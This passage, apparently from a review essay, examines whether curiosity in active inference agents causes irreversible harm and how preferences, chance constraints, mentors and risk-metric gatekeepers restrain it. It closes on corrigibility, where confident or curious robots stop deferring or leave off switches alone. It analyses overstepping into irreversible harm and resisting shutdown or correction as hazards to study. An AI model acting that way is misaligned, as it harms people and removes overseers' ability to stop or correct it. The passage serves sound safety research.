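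The proof takes only a few steps. If some experiment is worth its penalty, the one the agent picks must be too, because the agent picks the best. The expected penalty at each step is therefore at most β times the expected information gain. The expected gains cannot add up to more than the initial uncertainty, so the expected penalties cannot add up to more than β times that amount. By the distinguishability condition, an agent that still believes wrong hypotheses must also expect some penalty. A limit on the total penalty is therefore a limit on the total error as well, and dividing by the number of steps, T, gives

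average belief in wrong hypotheses ≤ β × initial uncertainty / (A × T)

If β varies, the formula uses its largest value. With eight equally likely hypotheses, a β of 2 and an A of 0.1, the limit falls to 1% after about 4,160 steps.

Li and colleagues state the theorem as a bound on the error at the final step, but their proof bounds only the average error over time. An average error of 1% over 4,160 steps would still allow the agent to be completely wrong for the last 41. Anyone relying on the agent at a particular moment would need a stronger result.

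### What the truth can cost

The middle of the proof also limits what the agent pays for its knowledge:

total expected penalty ≤ β × initial uncertainty

With eight equally likely hypotheses and a β of 2, the agent gives up at most about 4.2 units in total by investigating, however long it runs. With the original T-maze preferences, a loss is about 4.1 units worse than a reward, so the agent could give up about as much over the whole investigation as it would by accepting one certain loss.

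The limit also tightens as the agent becomes more certain. At a β of 2, the largest total penalty it will accept to answer a question falls from 1.39 units at even odds to 0.11 when it is 99% sure of the answer. But the limit applies only to the total, so the agent could incur all of it in one experiment, which matters most if the harm cannot be undone.

The limit depends on the size of the agent's model. For the earlier agent with the locked thousand-byte file, it would be about 11,090 units at a β of 2, which is too high to offer much protection.

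The limit also holds only while β meets the curiosity condition, which may require β to keep growing. Suppose every available experiment has a penalty of at least 0.1. When the best experiment yields 0.01 nats, β has to be at least 10, and when it yields 0.001 nats, at least 100. An agent whose β stays at 2 would pass the limit of 4.2 units within 42 steps, so the condition must fail before then. After that, the agent picks the least bad experiment, and the proof no longer limits its total penalty or guarantees that it will learn.

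The formula counts only the penalties the agent expects. If none of its eight hypotheses allows for an experiment's real danger, the agent expects no penalty and stays within its limit, whatever damage it does. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their results can degrade when the model is wrong, the world changes or the agent sees only part of its situation, and they warn against treating the guarantees as "blanket safety assurances". Supporters of built-in curiosity want it to correct wrong models, but the proof covers only errors that the agent's model already allows for.

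### How much curiosity worked best

Li and colleagues tested the theorem in a small artificial problem with six hidden states and four actions. One action distinguished the states clearly, and the other three hardly did. They tried β at 2.0, 0.8 and 0.05, and the agent's beliefs settled on the truth only if β was large enough. Learning was faster when the agent started with more belief in the true state, or when the hypotheses were easier to tell apart. Learning stalled when the distinguishability measure was negative, meaning that the wrong hypotheses predicted lower penalties than the truth, so the gap in the theorem corresponded to a real failure in this test.

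A second theorem concerns regret, which measures how far the agent's results fall short of the best possible ones. It applies to agents that model an unknown function with a Gaussian process, a standard way of predicting a smooth function from a few noisy measurements. With high probability,

total regret ≤ cost of curiosity + cost of imprecise predictions + total error in the penalty estimates

The curiosity term is β times the most information that the agent's observations could carry. The last term is the sum, over all steps, of the largest possible gap between the agent's estimated penalty and the true one. If that gap stays at 0.1 for 1,000 steps, it adds 100 to the limit. Curiosity about the world does not reduce this term, so an agent can learn exactly how the world works and still pursue the wrong goal.

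Li and colleagues tested this on a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses an option and sees only the result of that choice. The agent searched 200 points on a line for the highest value of an unknown function, with β set to 6.0, 3.0, 1.0 or 0.3. Once there was enough curiosity, a smaller β gave lower regret, because a more curious agent chose informative but poor options more often. When Li and colleagues made the penalty estimates wrong, regret grew with the error's size and duration. The agent's penalty estimate used the best achievable value, which the researchers had calculated from the true function, an advantage few real agents would have.

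The next tests were more realistic. In the first, an agent took measurements of a chemical plume to find its source, estimate the wind or work out which of six possible sources were active. Its sensor had a maximum reading, and each measurement above it counted as a penalty of 1, so the total expected penalty was the number of overloaded readings the agent expected. If an agent starts with 400 equally likely source locations and meets the curiosity condition throughout, that number is at most 6 times β.

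The measurements were most informative about the source's location and least informative about which sources were active, so the agent needed a larger β, the weight on information gain, for the second question. When β was too large, however, the agent's estimates got worse, even though the whole purpose of the task was to learn. This was probably because only readings within the sensor's range were valid, and an agent with a very large β gave too little weight to staying within it.

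In the final test, an agent decided how to use local energy sources in a simulated power grid. It had to balance fair voltage, cost, supply to priority areas and resilience, without initially knowing how much each mattered. One version kept a fixed, mistaken estimate that gave priority areas a weight of 10 instead of the correct 2, and its regret kept growing at a roughly steady rate. Other versions asked a decision-maker which of two outcomes was better, choosing the questions partly for the information the answers would provide. Their regret levelled off as their estimates improved.

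This supports Da Costa and colleagues' hope that curious agents will learn what people want, at least when designers make the agents uncertain about it. Even with the correct goals, the agent needed enough curiosity for its regret to settle, and any increase in β beyond that point made it accumulate more regret along the way.

All these tests were small. In their published graphs, Li and colleagues averaged five runs and drew error bars of only a fifth of a standard deviation, which makes the differences between settings look clearer than the variation between runs warrants. The general pattern is the same across the tests. An agent with too little curiosity stops learning, and one with too much sacrifices performance to gather information it does not need. The right amount differs from task to task, and a designer may not know it in advance.

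### Ten games with and without curiosity

*AXIOM* (2025) reports a more direct test of the drawbacks of this learning. Researchers at VERSES and several universities developed AXIOM, an active inference agent that learns simple video games from screen pixels. It divides each image into objects, learns how they move and interact, and plans up to 32 steps ahead. It has between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, which makes it much larger than the maze agents.

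The formula printed for its planner appears to contain a misprint, a sign that would make the agent avoid information. The developers describe the agent as seeking information, and the planning algorithm in the appendix adds the information gain to the predicted reward. The algorithm gives information gain a weight of 0.1, so one nat counts as much as a tenth of a point of reward.

The developers tested AXIOM on ten games, with and without the information term. They ran each version ten times per game, with a different random seed each time, for 10,000 steps per run. In most of the games, an agent gains a point for a success and loses one for a failure. The table gives the average total reward and the standard deviation between runs.

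| Game | With the information term | Without it | Change when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross | −68 ± 36 | −7 ± 3 | +61 |
| Aviate | −90 ± 19 | −71 ± 16 | +19 |
| Fruits | 182 ± 21 | 200 ± 20 | +18 |
| Drive | −49 ± 4 | −32 ± 2 | +17 |
| Gold | 190 ± 18 | 207 ± 17 | +17 |
| Jump | −55 ± 9 | −43 ± 26 | +12 |
| Explode | 180 ± 30 | 190 ± 16 | +10 |
| Hunt | 206 ± 20 | 216 ± 11 | +10 |
| Impact | 189 ± 45 | 181 ± 72 | −8 |
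| Bounce | 27 ± 13 | 8 ± 19 | −19 |

The agent without curiosity had the higher average in eight of the ten games. This suggests that curiosity lowers scores, but the evidence is weak, because a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time if curiosity made no difference. Only in Cross and Drive does the gap exceed the spread in both sets of runs. In those two games, the curious agent also scored below both reinforcement learning systems the developers used for comparison, while the agent without curiosity scored above both.

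The developers explain that collisions are informative at first because the agent does not know what they do. The information term therefore encourages it to collide several times, and in most of these games the agent loses a point for each collision. In Bounce, which resembles table tennis, the term helped the agent earn rewards sooner.

In Cross, the player has to cross a road with eight lanes of traffic. The agent without curiosity hit the nearest cars a few times and then stopped trying to cross, which is why its total of −7 was better than the curious agent's −68. It made the same mistake as the goal-directed bacteria, which was to stop collecting evidence after a bad early experience. An agent that never learns to cross has failed at its task if nobody gets hurt, but if each collision injured someone, people would want it to stop after the first.

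Another version of AXIOM helps explain why the curious agent did so badly in Cross. Every 500 steps, the standard agent merges similar experiences into a single category. This usually helps it apply what it learns in one place to another. Without merging, its total in Gold fell from 190 to 45. But in Cross, merging put all the safe steps up the road into one familiar category, so the agent expected to learn little from further safe steps and still expected to learn a lot from the different kinds of car. The version without merging had the same curiosity term, but it gave each position on the road its own category. This shifted the agent's curiosity from the cars to places it had seldom visited, including the far side of the road, and its average total improved from −68 to −34.

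Giving the agent more knowledge at the start also reduced the points it lost while learning. The developers built a version with a preset distance at which objects affect each other, so the agent did not have to learn it by experiment. Its totals rose to −18 in Cross and −22 in Drive. The agent was still curious, but it had less to learn by colliding with things. However, someone has to tune the distance for each game.

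Curiosity has little chance to help in these games, because the developers designed them so that people could learn them within minutes and succeed without difficult exploration. The developers expect information gain to matter more in games where rewards are hard to find. The test shows that curiosity can have large drawbacks when an agent could do well without much exploring, but it does not settle whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks in harder environments.

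### Whether the curiosity fades

*AXIOM* provides some evidence that curiosity weakens as an agent learns. In the game Explode, where the player catches falling bombs in a bucket, the agent's expected information gain fell during training while its expected reward rose. According to *AXIOM*, information gain drove the agent's performance only for the first few hundred of the 10,000 steps.

Theory predicts a decline like this when an agent learns about something that stays the same. Suppose the agent is estimating how often a biased coin lands heads. After n tosses, the next one is expected to yield about 1/(2n) nats of information about the bias. This expected gain falls to 0.005 nats after 100 tosses and 0.0005 after 1,000, but it never reaches zero.

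An agent that expands its own model can become curious again. AXIOM creates a new category when its existing ones explain an observation poorly, and the formula should reward it for investigating that category because it has little experience of anything in it. When the developers changed the colours of all the objects halfway through training, AXIOM often treated the recoloured objects as new kinds of thing and had to learn again how they behaved, which is consistent with this. Its rewards dropped in several games and then recovered. When the developers had the agent identify objects by shape alone, the colour change had no effect in some games.

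The agent had little to learn from this change, because the objects behaved as before. But an agent that investigates by colliding with things could repeat its collisions after a cosmetic change. A designer who tested the agent before the change and found that its curiosity had faded would not know how it would behave afterwards.

If hidden states keep changing, like the coin that someone tosses under a cup every minute, curiosity can persist and the limit on the total penalty keeps rising. At a β of 2, a thousand tosses would raise that limit by about 1,386 units.

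Designers could make the agent less curious over time by reducing β, but Li and colleagues' suggestions for adjusting it conflict near the end of an investigation. They suggest raising β when the expected information gain is small, to keep the agent learning. They also suggest starting with a large β and reducing it as the agent becomes more confident, to keep its regret low. Near the end, the agent is confident and has little left to learn, so both suggestions apply. Reducing β then may remove the guarantee that the agent will correct its remaining errors, while raising it makes the agent willing to accept a larger penalty for each nat of information, including information about other things. If β had risen to 100 to resolve the last doubts about one question, the agent would accept a penalty of up to 69 units to answer a new fifty-fifty question.

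## Whether preferences and constraints can keep exploration from causing irreversible harm

When AXIOM lost a point in a collision, it could win the point back later in the game. Mistakes are also recoverable in the regret theorem of Li and colleagues, because the agent chooses from the same options at every step, whatever it did before. Outside games and proofs, some mistakes can't be undone. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) point out that no amount of good driving makes up for a crash. They call irreparable errors catastrophes and note that nearly all of learning theory assumes there are none.

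### Why averages mislead when one mistake is final

Learning theorists usually judge an agent by its average regret per step. The agent passes if that average falls to zero over a long run, even if it made serious mistakes along the way. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue for multiplying the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step instead of adding up payoffs, because an agent survives a run only if it survives every step.

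Suppose an agent's risk of catastrophe is 1/2 on the first step, 1/3 on the second, 1/4 on the third and so on. After 999 steps, its average risk per step is 0.65%, but its chance of having survived is 0.1%. Both numbers approach zero as the run continues. If the risk falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the average also approaches zero, but the chance of survival never drops below one half. An average risk that approaches zero is therefore compatible with both certain eventual catastrophe and an even chance of avoiding it forever.

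Some measures hide a catastrophe in another way, by comparing the agent's performance with the best possible from its current position. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues illustrate this with a problem they call Heaven or Hell. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no information about which is which. By these measures, an agent in Hell is successful, because every action there is equally good.

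No agent can guarantee a high reward in this problem by trial and error. An agent needs to know something in advance or have someone to ask, unless its designers can make every error recoverable.

### Agents that try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that an agent that explores very thoroughly eventually runs into disaster. Their theorem covers agents guaranteed to learn to act well in any environment a computer program could describe. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if its expected future reward approaches the best available from its current position, with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap between the two approaches zero on average over time. An agent stuck in a trap can meet either standard.

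Cohen and colleagues discuss three agents that meet at least the weaker standard. Two of them, BayesExp and Inq, explore by seeking information. BayesExp explores whenever its expected information gain exceeds a threshold that shrinks over time, while Inq explores with a probability that rises with the expected gain. When exploring, both choose the actions they expect to teach them the most about their environment, much as an active inference agent without preferences would.

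The theorem assumes that no course of action leads to nearly maximal reward for ever, which Cohen and colleagues call the No Heaven assumption. An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps returning to a recognisable kind of situation where a fixed plan, lasting a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed positive probability. If the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or stop being accessible in this sense.

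The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose it tried some plan 50 times and never again. The real environment could be indistinguishable so far from one in which the 51st attempt would bring maximal reward forever. The agent would fall short of the best possible result in that other environment, which contradicts the guarantee. The same reasoning applies after any number of attempts, so the agent never stops trying the plan. If each attempt has a 1% chance of causing disaster, the chance of avoiding it falls to 0.7% after 500 attempts and continues towards zero.

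The result is slightly weaker for a weakly asymptotically optimal agent. The event either happens or stops being *regularly* accessible, meaning that opportunities for it no longer make up a lasting share of the agent's time.

The "cat" of the title is the agent. If the event is the agent's own destruction, losing access to it means the agent is incapacitated, since an advanced agent that can't find a way to destroy itself can do very little. But the theorem covers any event, including irreversible harm to people. Losing access to that kind of event could be good, because it might mean that someone had removed the last opportunity for the harm. The theorem does not predict whether the event will happen or the agent will lose access to it.

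### Whether the theorem reaches agents with preferences

As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, although it bothered him that he might be missing out. An agent with preferences can also choose not to test a risky action. It is then not asymptotically optimal, so the theorem does not apply to it.

Cohen and colleagues show this with AIXI, the idealised reward maximiser that Hayashi and Takahashi also studied. In a simplified example, one action always gives half a point. Another has an even chance of never giving any points. Otherwise, it gives nothing until some unknown step and one point from then on. The agent values each step's reward at 90% of the previous step's. Trying the uncertain action is worthwhile at the start. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever give points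 falls to 1 in 103, and the agent's best choice is never to try it again.

Adding a curiosity term postpones this decision but need not prevent it. Suppose one point of reward is worth one nat. After step 100, another attempt would yield at most 0.055 nats. Much later, when the yield is close to that maximum, an attempt would lower the expected reward by about 0.45 points, so the agent would try again only if β were above about 8. Each further failure leaves less to learn, so at any fixed β the agent eventually gives up. The theorem would apply again if a designer kept raising β fast enough to guarantee the best eventual result in every possible environment. Li and colleagues' advice to raise β when information becomes scarce goes in that direction.

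Random choice can also lead an agent to try everything, even without curiosity, because it leaves even bad policies some chance of being selected. In the first section's T-maze, an agent with a precision of 4 enters an arm blindly in only about 0.15% of trials, and half of those entries end in a loss. Over 1,000 separate trials, its chance of at least one loss is 52%. If the loss were fatal, the designer would have to make the agent always take the best-scoring policy, or exclude some policies before it chooses.

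### How preferences act as a brake

Preferences restrain a curious agent by putting a price on harm in nats. Suppose a probe will settle a fifty-fifty question, which is worth 0.693 nats, but has a 10% chance of causing harm. If the agent prefers normality to harm by a factor of *r*, the harm adds ln *r* to the penalty. The agent probes if

chance of harm × ln *r* < β × information gain

With β at 1, the agent probes if harm is 100 times less preferred than a normal outcome, because the expected penalty is only 0.46. If harm is 10,000 times less preferred, the expected penalty rises to 0.92 and the agent refrains. At a factor of 1,024, the expected penalty equals the value of the information the agent would gain by probing.

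| How many times less preferred the harm is | Expected cost of a 10% chance of harm | Largest chance of harm the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 15% |
| 10,000 | 0.92 | 7.5% |
| 1 million | 1.38 | 5.0% |
| 1 billion | 2.07 | 3.3% |

The penalty grows only with the logarithm of the factor by which the harm is less preferred than normality, so squaring that factor only halves the risk that the agent will accept. To bring that risk down to 0.1%, a designer would have to set the factor at about 10³⁰¹. People asked to state their preferences as probabilities are unlikely to suggest such a number, but a designer can avoid the problem by setting the penalty directly, in this case at 693 nats.

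Enough information can outweigh any finite penalty. The agent that refuses to run the probe to settle one fifty-fifty question, at a penalty of 0.92, will run it to settle two, because the two answers are worth 1.39 nats. Even a rule that designers call a constraint may be only a finite penalty. In Li and colleagues' plume search, each sensor overload carried a penalty of 1 unit, so an agent with a β of 2 would accept a guaranteed overload to gain more than half a nat of information.

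One response is to limit what counts as information. In *Pragmatic Curiosity*, designers name the hidden quantities that could change what the agent should do if it knew more about them, and the agent gets credit only for learning about those. If the only such quantity is which of eight faults a machine has, curiosity can add at most 2.08 nats to an action's score at a β of 1, however much else the agent might discover. This works only if designers know in advance which questions matter, and the agent loses its curiosity about all the others.

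The expected penalty also depends on the agent's own forecast. If the true chance of harm is 10% but the agent estimates it at 1%, the expected penalty at a factor of 10,000 falls from 0.92 to 0.09 and the agent probes. If the agent does not foresee the harm at all, the expected penalty is zero. A harm can also go unpenalized when the agent predicts the event correctly but nobody has told it that the event is bad. Changing the size of the penalty fixes neither problem.

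### Giving a harm zero probability

The simplest way to ensure that the value of information never outweighs the penalty for a harm is to make the penalty infinite, by setting the harm's preferred probability to zero. An agent that samples policies with probabilities based on their scores will then never pick one that it believes could cause the harm.

The rule works well in a maze with a handful of definite outcomes, where an agent can be certain that a policy is safe. Most models of the physical world never allow that certainty. If a model describes the wind with a Gaussian distribution, for example, every flight has some tiny chance of a crash. Every policy then gets an infinite penalty, so the agent cannot tell a one-in-a-billion risk from an even chance. A programmer might avoid this by replacing zero with a very small number such as 10⁻¹⁶, but that makes the penalty finite again. The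 penalty would be about 37 nats, and the information from an experiment that settled 54 fifty-fifty questions would outweigh it.

Designers who use zeros need a complete list of the harms that matter, and the agent needs a model that can rule them out. This protection also makes the agent give up every experiment that it cannot prove harmless, including experiments that would have shown which suspected harms were not real risks.

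### Limiting the chance of harm

A designer can instead allow a small chance of harm and forbid anything above it. *Chance-Constrained Active Inference* (van de Laar, Şenöz and colleagues, 2021) describes a method for this. The designer marks out a safe region and sets ε, the largest probability the agent may assign to being outside it. If the agent predicts a larger probability, the method scales the probability outside the region down to ε and the probability inside it up to 1 − ε. It then works backwards from this corrected prediction to an action that would bring it about.

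They tested it on a simulated drone that had to stay above a height of 1 while gusts with a variance of 0.2 pushed it up and down. The limit on its chance of dropping below that height was 1%. For comparison, a second drone had no limit but had preferred heights that formed a bell curve around 2, with about 1% of the curve below 1. Each drone flew 10,000 times, with a downdraught partway through each flight.

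The share of flights in which the limited drone was too low mostly stayed under 1%, while the share for the drone with preferences systematically exceeded 1%. The drone with preferences steered for an expected height of 2, from which ordinary gusts take it below 1 about 1.3% of the time. The limited drone had to climb until it expected to be at 2.04 or higher. The drone with preferences also kept pushing itself down whenever it was above 2, which the limited drone did not do. So giving an unwanted outcome a preferred probability of 1% does not keep its actual probability to 1%.

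The limit applied to each moment separately, so it had the same problem as averages. A drone with an independent 1% risk at each of 100 steps has a 63% chance of dropping too low at least once. To keep the total risk near 1%, the designer would have to set the limit at 0.01% per step, and the drone would have to fly at a height of about 2.66.

The method also assumes that the agent knows a great deal. The drone knew its exact height, how its movements changed it and how strong the gusts were likely to be. If the variance of the gusts were twice what the drone believed, its 1% limit would allow a 5% risk. Other aims could also make the limit less effective. When van de Laar and colleagues added a preference for small movements, the drone corrected its height more smoothly but spent longer in the unsafe region.

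The tests used a form of free energy without the information term, so they did not show whether the limit would hold against curiosity. The paper mentions that a designer could add the term back. An agent that strictly applied a 1% limit would then refuse the probe with a 10% chance of harm, whatever it might learn, and would never learn anything that required such risks. Below the limit, curiosity could still lead it to take more risk. If harm were 10,000 times less preferred than normality, the agent would raise its risk from 0.1% to 0.9% for any information worth more than 0.07 nats.

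### Lowering curiosity over time

Li and colleagues suggest starting with a large β and then reducing it. This suits situations where mistakes are recoverable, because the agent can use early lessons for longer. When mistakes are irreversible, the agent takes its largest risks when it knows least about what is dangerous. If harm is 10,000 times less preferred than normality, an agent with a β of 4 would accept a 30% chance of harm to settle a fifty-fifty question. It would accept a 7.5% chance at a β of 1 and a 0.75% chance at a β of 0.1.

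The schedule makes more sense if the agent spends its curious period somewhere safe, such as a simulation or a laboratory. Cohen and colleagues compare this to childhood, when parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that exploring can lead to a broken arm but not a broken neck, and hope the child learns what to leave alone before growing up.

The agent then has to learn about every serious danger before it leaves, and it gives up much of its ability to learn afterwards. Plaut and colleagues doubt this can be enough, since a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet situations that were not in its training. A designer could instead start with a small β and raise it as the agent learns which experiments are harmless. But if β starts too low, the agent may never run the experiments that would justify raising it.

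### Letting a mentor explore

An agent can also learn about dangerous things by watching someone who already knows how to avoid them. Cohen and colleagues designed a curious agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor. The more Mentee expects to learn from watching the mentor act, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose the next action. Otherwise, it takes the action it expects to earn the most reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor, and that the probability of it handing over control approaches zero.

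Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on a grid of 100 squares, each with a 20% chance of holding a trap in which the agent would lose 30 points per step forever. Its mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. BayesExp, Inq and a third asymptotically optimal agent explored until they fell into traps. Mentee earned more than any of them or its mentor, while handing control to the mentor on about 7% of steps. Its exploration was as safe as the mentor's behaviour, but Cohen and colleagues warn that it could still take an untested and disastrous action while pursuing reward if it wrongly assumed the action was safe.

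Cohen and Hutter (2020) address this second danger in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent ranks its hypotheses about the world from most to least likely and considers just enough of them to cover a set share of its belief, such as 95%. It then chooses the plan with the best worst case across those hypotheses. It may ask its mentor to act when it thinks the mentor could do much better than this worst case, and it always asks when every plan has a worst case of zero.

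Expected free energy averages over hypotheses, so an unlikely danger has little influence on it. Suppose an agent gives a 0.1% chance to the hypothesis that an experiment is certain to cause a harm, and that the harm carries a penalty of 9.21 nats. The harm adds only 0.009 nats to the average, which a trivial piece of information would outweigh. A pessimistic agent instead plans for the worst case among the hypotheses it considers. If those must cover 99.95% of its belief, it cannot leave this one out, so it treats the harm as its worst case.

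The main safety theorem covers harms that nobody has thought to describe. Take any event that has never happened. Alongside the true model of the world, the agent also considers a twin model that makes the same predictions until the event occurs, after which all rewards are zero. No evidence can separate the two models beforehand, so the twin stays as plausible, relative to the true model, as it was at the start. If the agent covers enough of its belief to include the twin, causing the event has a worst case of zero, and the agent either does something else or asks the mentor. Cohen and Hutter show that

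probability that the agent ever causes the event first ≤ (1 − share of belief covered) / (starting belief in the twin)

The share may have to be extremely large. If the agent starts with a 1% belief in the true model and considers the twin a thousandth as likely as that model, it must cover all but a ten-millionth of its belief to keep the probability below 1%. Cohen and Hutter expect this to be less of a burden if the agent first watches its mentor, because its belief in the true model would grow.

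With enough pessimism, the agent in this theorem will probably never take an action that its mentor would never take. This also keeps the agent from being the first to do anything, because the theorem applies equally to an unprecedented cure and an unprecedented disaster. For the theorem to hold, the agent must already have the true model among its hypotheses, and the models must be able to recognise the harmful event. The designers must also trust the mentor not to cause it. The calculation is intractable in general.

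A mentor who only watched and vetoed dangerous actions would leave the agent freer to explore. But Cohen and Hutter point out that people often avoid a dangerous sequence of actions because it is too complicated to occur to them, so a mentor might not recognise the danger if an agent began to carry it out. A veto also helps only if the agent lets people use it.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, in general, an agent must keep consulting its mentor at a steady rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could have avoided it with certainty. The agent can become self-sufficient if two conditions hold. The mentor's way of acting must belong to a known class simple enough to learn in settings where mistakes are harmless, and an action the mentor considers right in one situation must be nearly as safe in similar ones. The total extra chance of catastrophe,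 not just the average per step, then approaches zero.

In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extend this to agents that also have to earn rewards, in environments that contain traps and never reset. Such an agent asks its mentor for help less and less often, while its average reward approaches the mentor's. It starts with no knowledge of the environment except a way to judge how similar two situations are. The guarantee weakens quickly as situations take more numbers to describe. With ten numbers, the agent has to run about four million times as long to halve the upper bound on its average regret.

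### Watching the agent with a risk metric

The last remedy leaves the agent's curiosity unchanged and gives another program the power to overrule the agent. *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI* (Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) proposes a gatekeeper that simulates what will happen if the agent carries on, scores the results against people's preferences, and intervenes if the score is too high. The agent does not see these preferences, which makes them harder to game. The score, called cumulative risk exposure, adds up free energy over the coming steps and gives less weight to later ones.

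Walters and colleagues tested gatekeepers in a highway simulator with 24 vehicles. Half were background traffic. The other 12 could drive in a Defensive style or in an aggressive one called Hotshot, which tolerated tailgating and abrupt lane changes. In one version, gatekeepers controlled the style of four of these 12 vehicles, and the other eight stayed in Hotshot. In another, gatekeepers controlled all 12. They ran each version 1,200 times, for up to 80 steps, along with two baselines in which all 12 vehicles kept to a single style.

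Every five steps, each gatekeeper simulated 128 possible futures, each ten steps long. It calculated a risk from collisions, speed and the distance to other vehicles, and averaged this with the risks that nearby gatekeepers reported. The threshold was 2, with a margin of 10% on either side to prevent constant switching. A vehicle went into Defensive mode when its risk rose above 2.2 and returned to Hotshot when the risk fell below 1.8.

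With four gatekeepers, the vehicles crashed slightly less than in the Hotshot baseline. With 12, they crashed about as rarely as Defensive drivers for the first half of the run, while driving almost as fast as Hotshot drivers. After that, they crashed more often than in the Defensive baseline. For most of the run, between 10% and 40% of the vehicles were in Defensive mode. At around step 25, the version with 12 gatekeepers had a clearly better overall score than either baseline. Crashes occurred in every version, including the one in which everyone drove defensively.

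These results support looking ahead and switching to a safer driving style, but they do not test free energy as a measure of risk. Walters and colleagues dropped the information term because the gatekeepers could see everything relevant in their simulations, which reduced the score to an ordinary discounted expected loss. They expect the full formula to matter more when gatekeepers cannot see everything. The vehicles also followed fixed driving rules, so they had no curiosity to restrain.

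The gatekeepers also had an accurate simulator, agreed preferences and a safer style to switch to. An agent doing something new might have none of these. A gatekeeper can also miss rare disasters. If it samples 128 futures, it has an 88% chance of missing a one-in-a-thousand event. The agent also gives up any experiment that the gatekeeper scores above the threshold, however valuable the result would be.

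If designers restore the information term, they have to choose its sign. Walters and colleagues suggest subtracting information gain from the risk in fields such as research, where exploration is welcome, and adding it where safety is critical. Subtracting it lets curiosity outweigh harm in the gatekeeper too. A plan with an expected penalty of 2.5 would normally trigger an intervention, but if it also resolved a question with two equally likely answers, its score would fall to 1.8 and the gatekeeper would let it through. Adding the term avoids this but turns the score into a version of the free energy of the future, under which a harmless look at the cue in the T-maze scored worse than staying put.

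## Whether a curious agent would accept correction and shutdown

A gatekeeper, a mentor's veto or an off switch can stop a dangerous experiment only if the agent lets itself be overruled. Soares and colleagues, who introduced corrigibility as a research problem in 2015, wanted agents that would accept correction and also tend to repair broken safety measures, such as shutdown buttons. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) compares this with a narrower version by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in which the agent shuts down when someone presses a button and doesn't try to prevent or cause the press.

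Curiosity seems to give an agent a reason to accept correction and shutdown, because a correction is evidence about what people want. This idea resembles a well-known result about agents that are unsure of their goals.

### Why an uncertain agent would defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose goal is to do what is good for a person, but which is uncertain exactly what that is. The robot can take a possible action immediately without consulting the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which has a value of 0. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off.

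Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields 0.2 on average. Waiting yields 0.6, because a rational person who knows what the action is worth will allow it when it is good and stop it when it is bad. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is

incentive to defer = the smaller of (average gain from good cases, average loss from bad cases)

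Here the robot's incentive to wait for the person's decision is 0.4, the smaller of 0.6 and 0.4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this incentive is never negative if the person is rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They compare this to the theorem that free information never hurts an ideal agent, since the person's decision gives the robot free information about the action. But the robot has no reason to wait if it regards shutdowns as random events rather than as evidence about the action.

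The incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more confident:

| Confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer | Incentive to defer | Most it can learn about the action's worth (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

At 99% confidence, the robot stops deferring if asking lowers its payoff by more than 0.01. Human error also makes deferring less worthwhile. If the person judges the action correctly with some fixed probability, deferring beats acting only when that probability is higher than the robot's own confidence, so a robot that is 99% sure would defer only to someone who is right more than 99% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as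 a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

Designers could try to keep the robot uncertain. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more doubt than the evidence warrants is less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Curiosity would also make it harder to keep the robot uncertain, because a curious robot tries to resolve its doubts.

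### What curiosity adds

The last column of the table shows how much curiosity could add to the incentive to defer. This assumes that one unit of worth counts as much as one nat of information, and that the agent can learn what the action is worth only by asking. Curiosity then raises the incentive from 0.40 to 1.07 at 60% confidence, but only from 0.01 to 0.07 at 99%. If asking carries a penalty of 0.05, an agent without curiosity stops asking once it is 95% sure, while a curious one continues until it is about 99.3% sure and then stops too.

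Even this benefit disappears if the agent would learn just as much by acting and watching what happens. The information terms then cancel, as they did for the assistant that could either ask its user a question or attempt the task.

A more basic difficulty is that the robot in the game wants whatever the person wants, whereas many active inference agents have fixed preferences of their own. Such an agent could be curious about a person's wishes and still not act on them. It learns that the person disapproves when they reach for the switch, so its curiosity about the person gives it no reason to let them press it. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result requires an agent that is already trying to serve a human's utility function, and that building one is a difficult open problem. An active inference agent could meet this requirement if its preferences depended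 on what people want, but it would then defer because it was uncertain about its goals, not because it was curious.

Curiosity can also weaken deference by giving the agent knowledge that people lack. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that helps someone delete files. The person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

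| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

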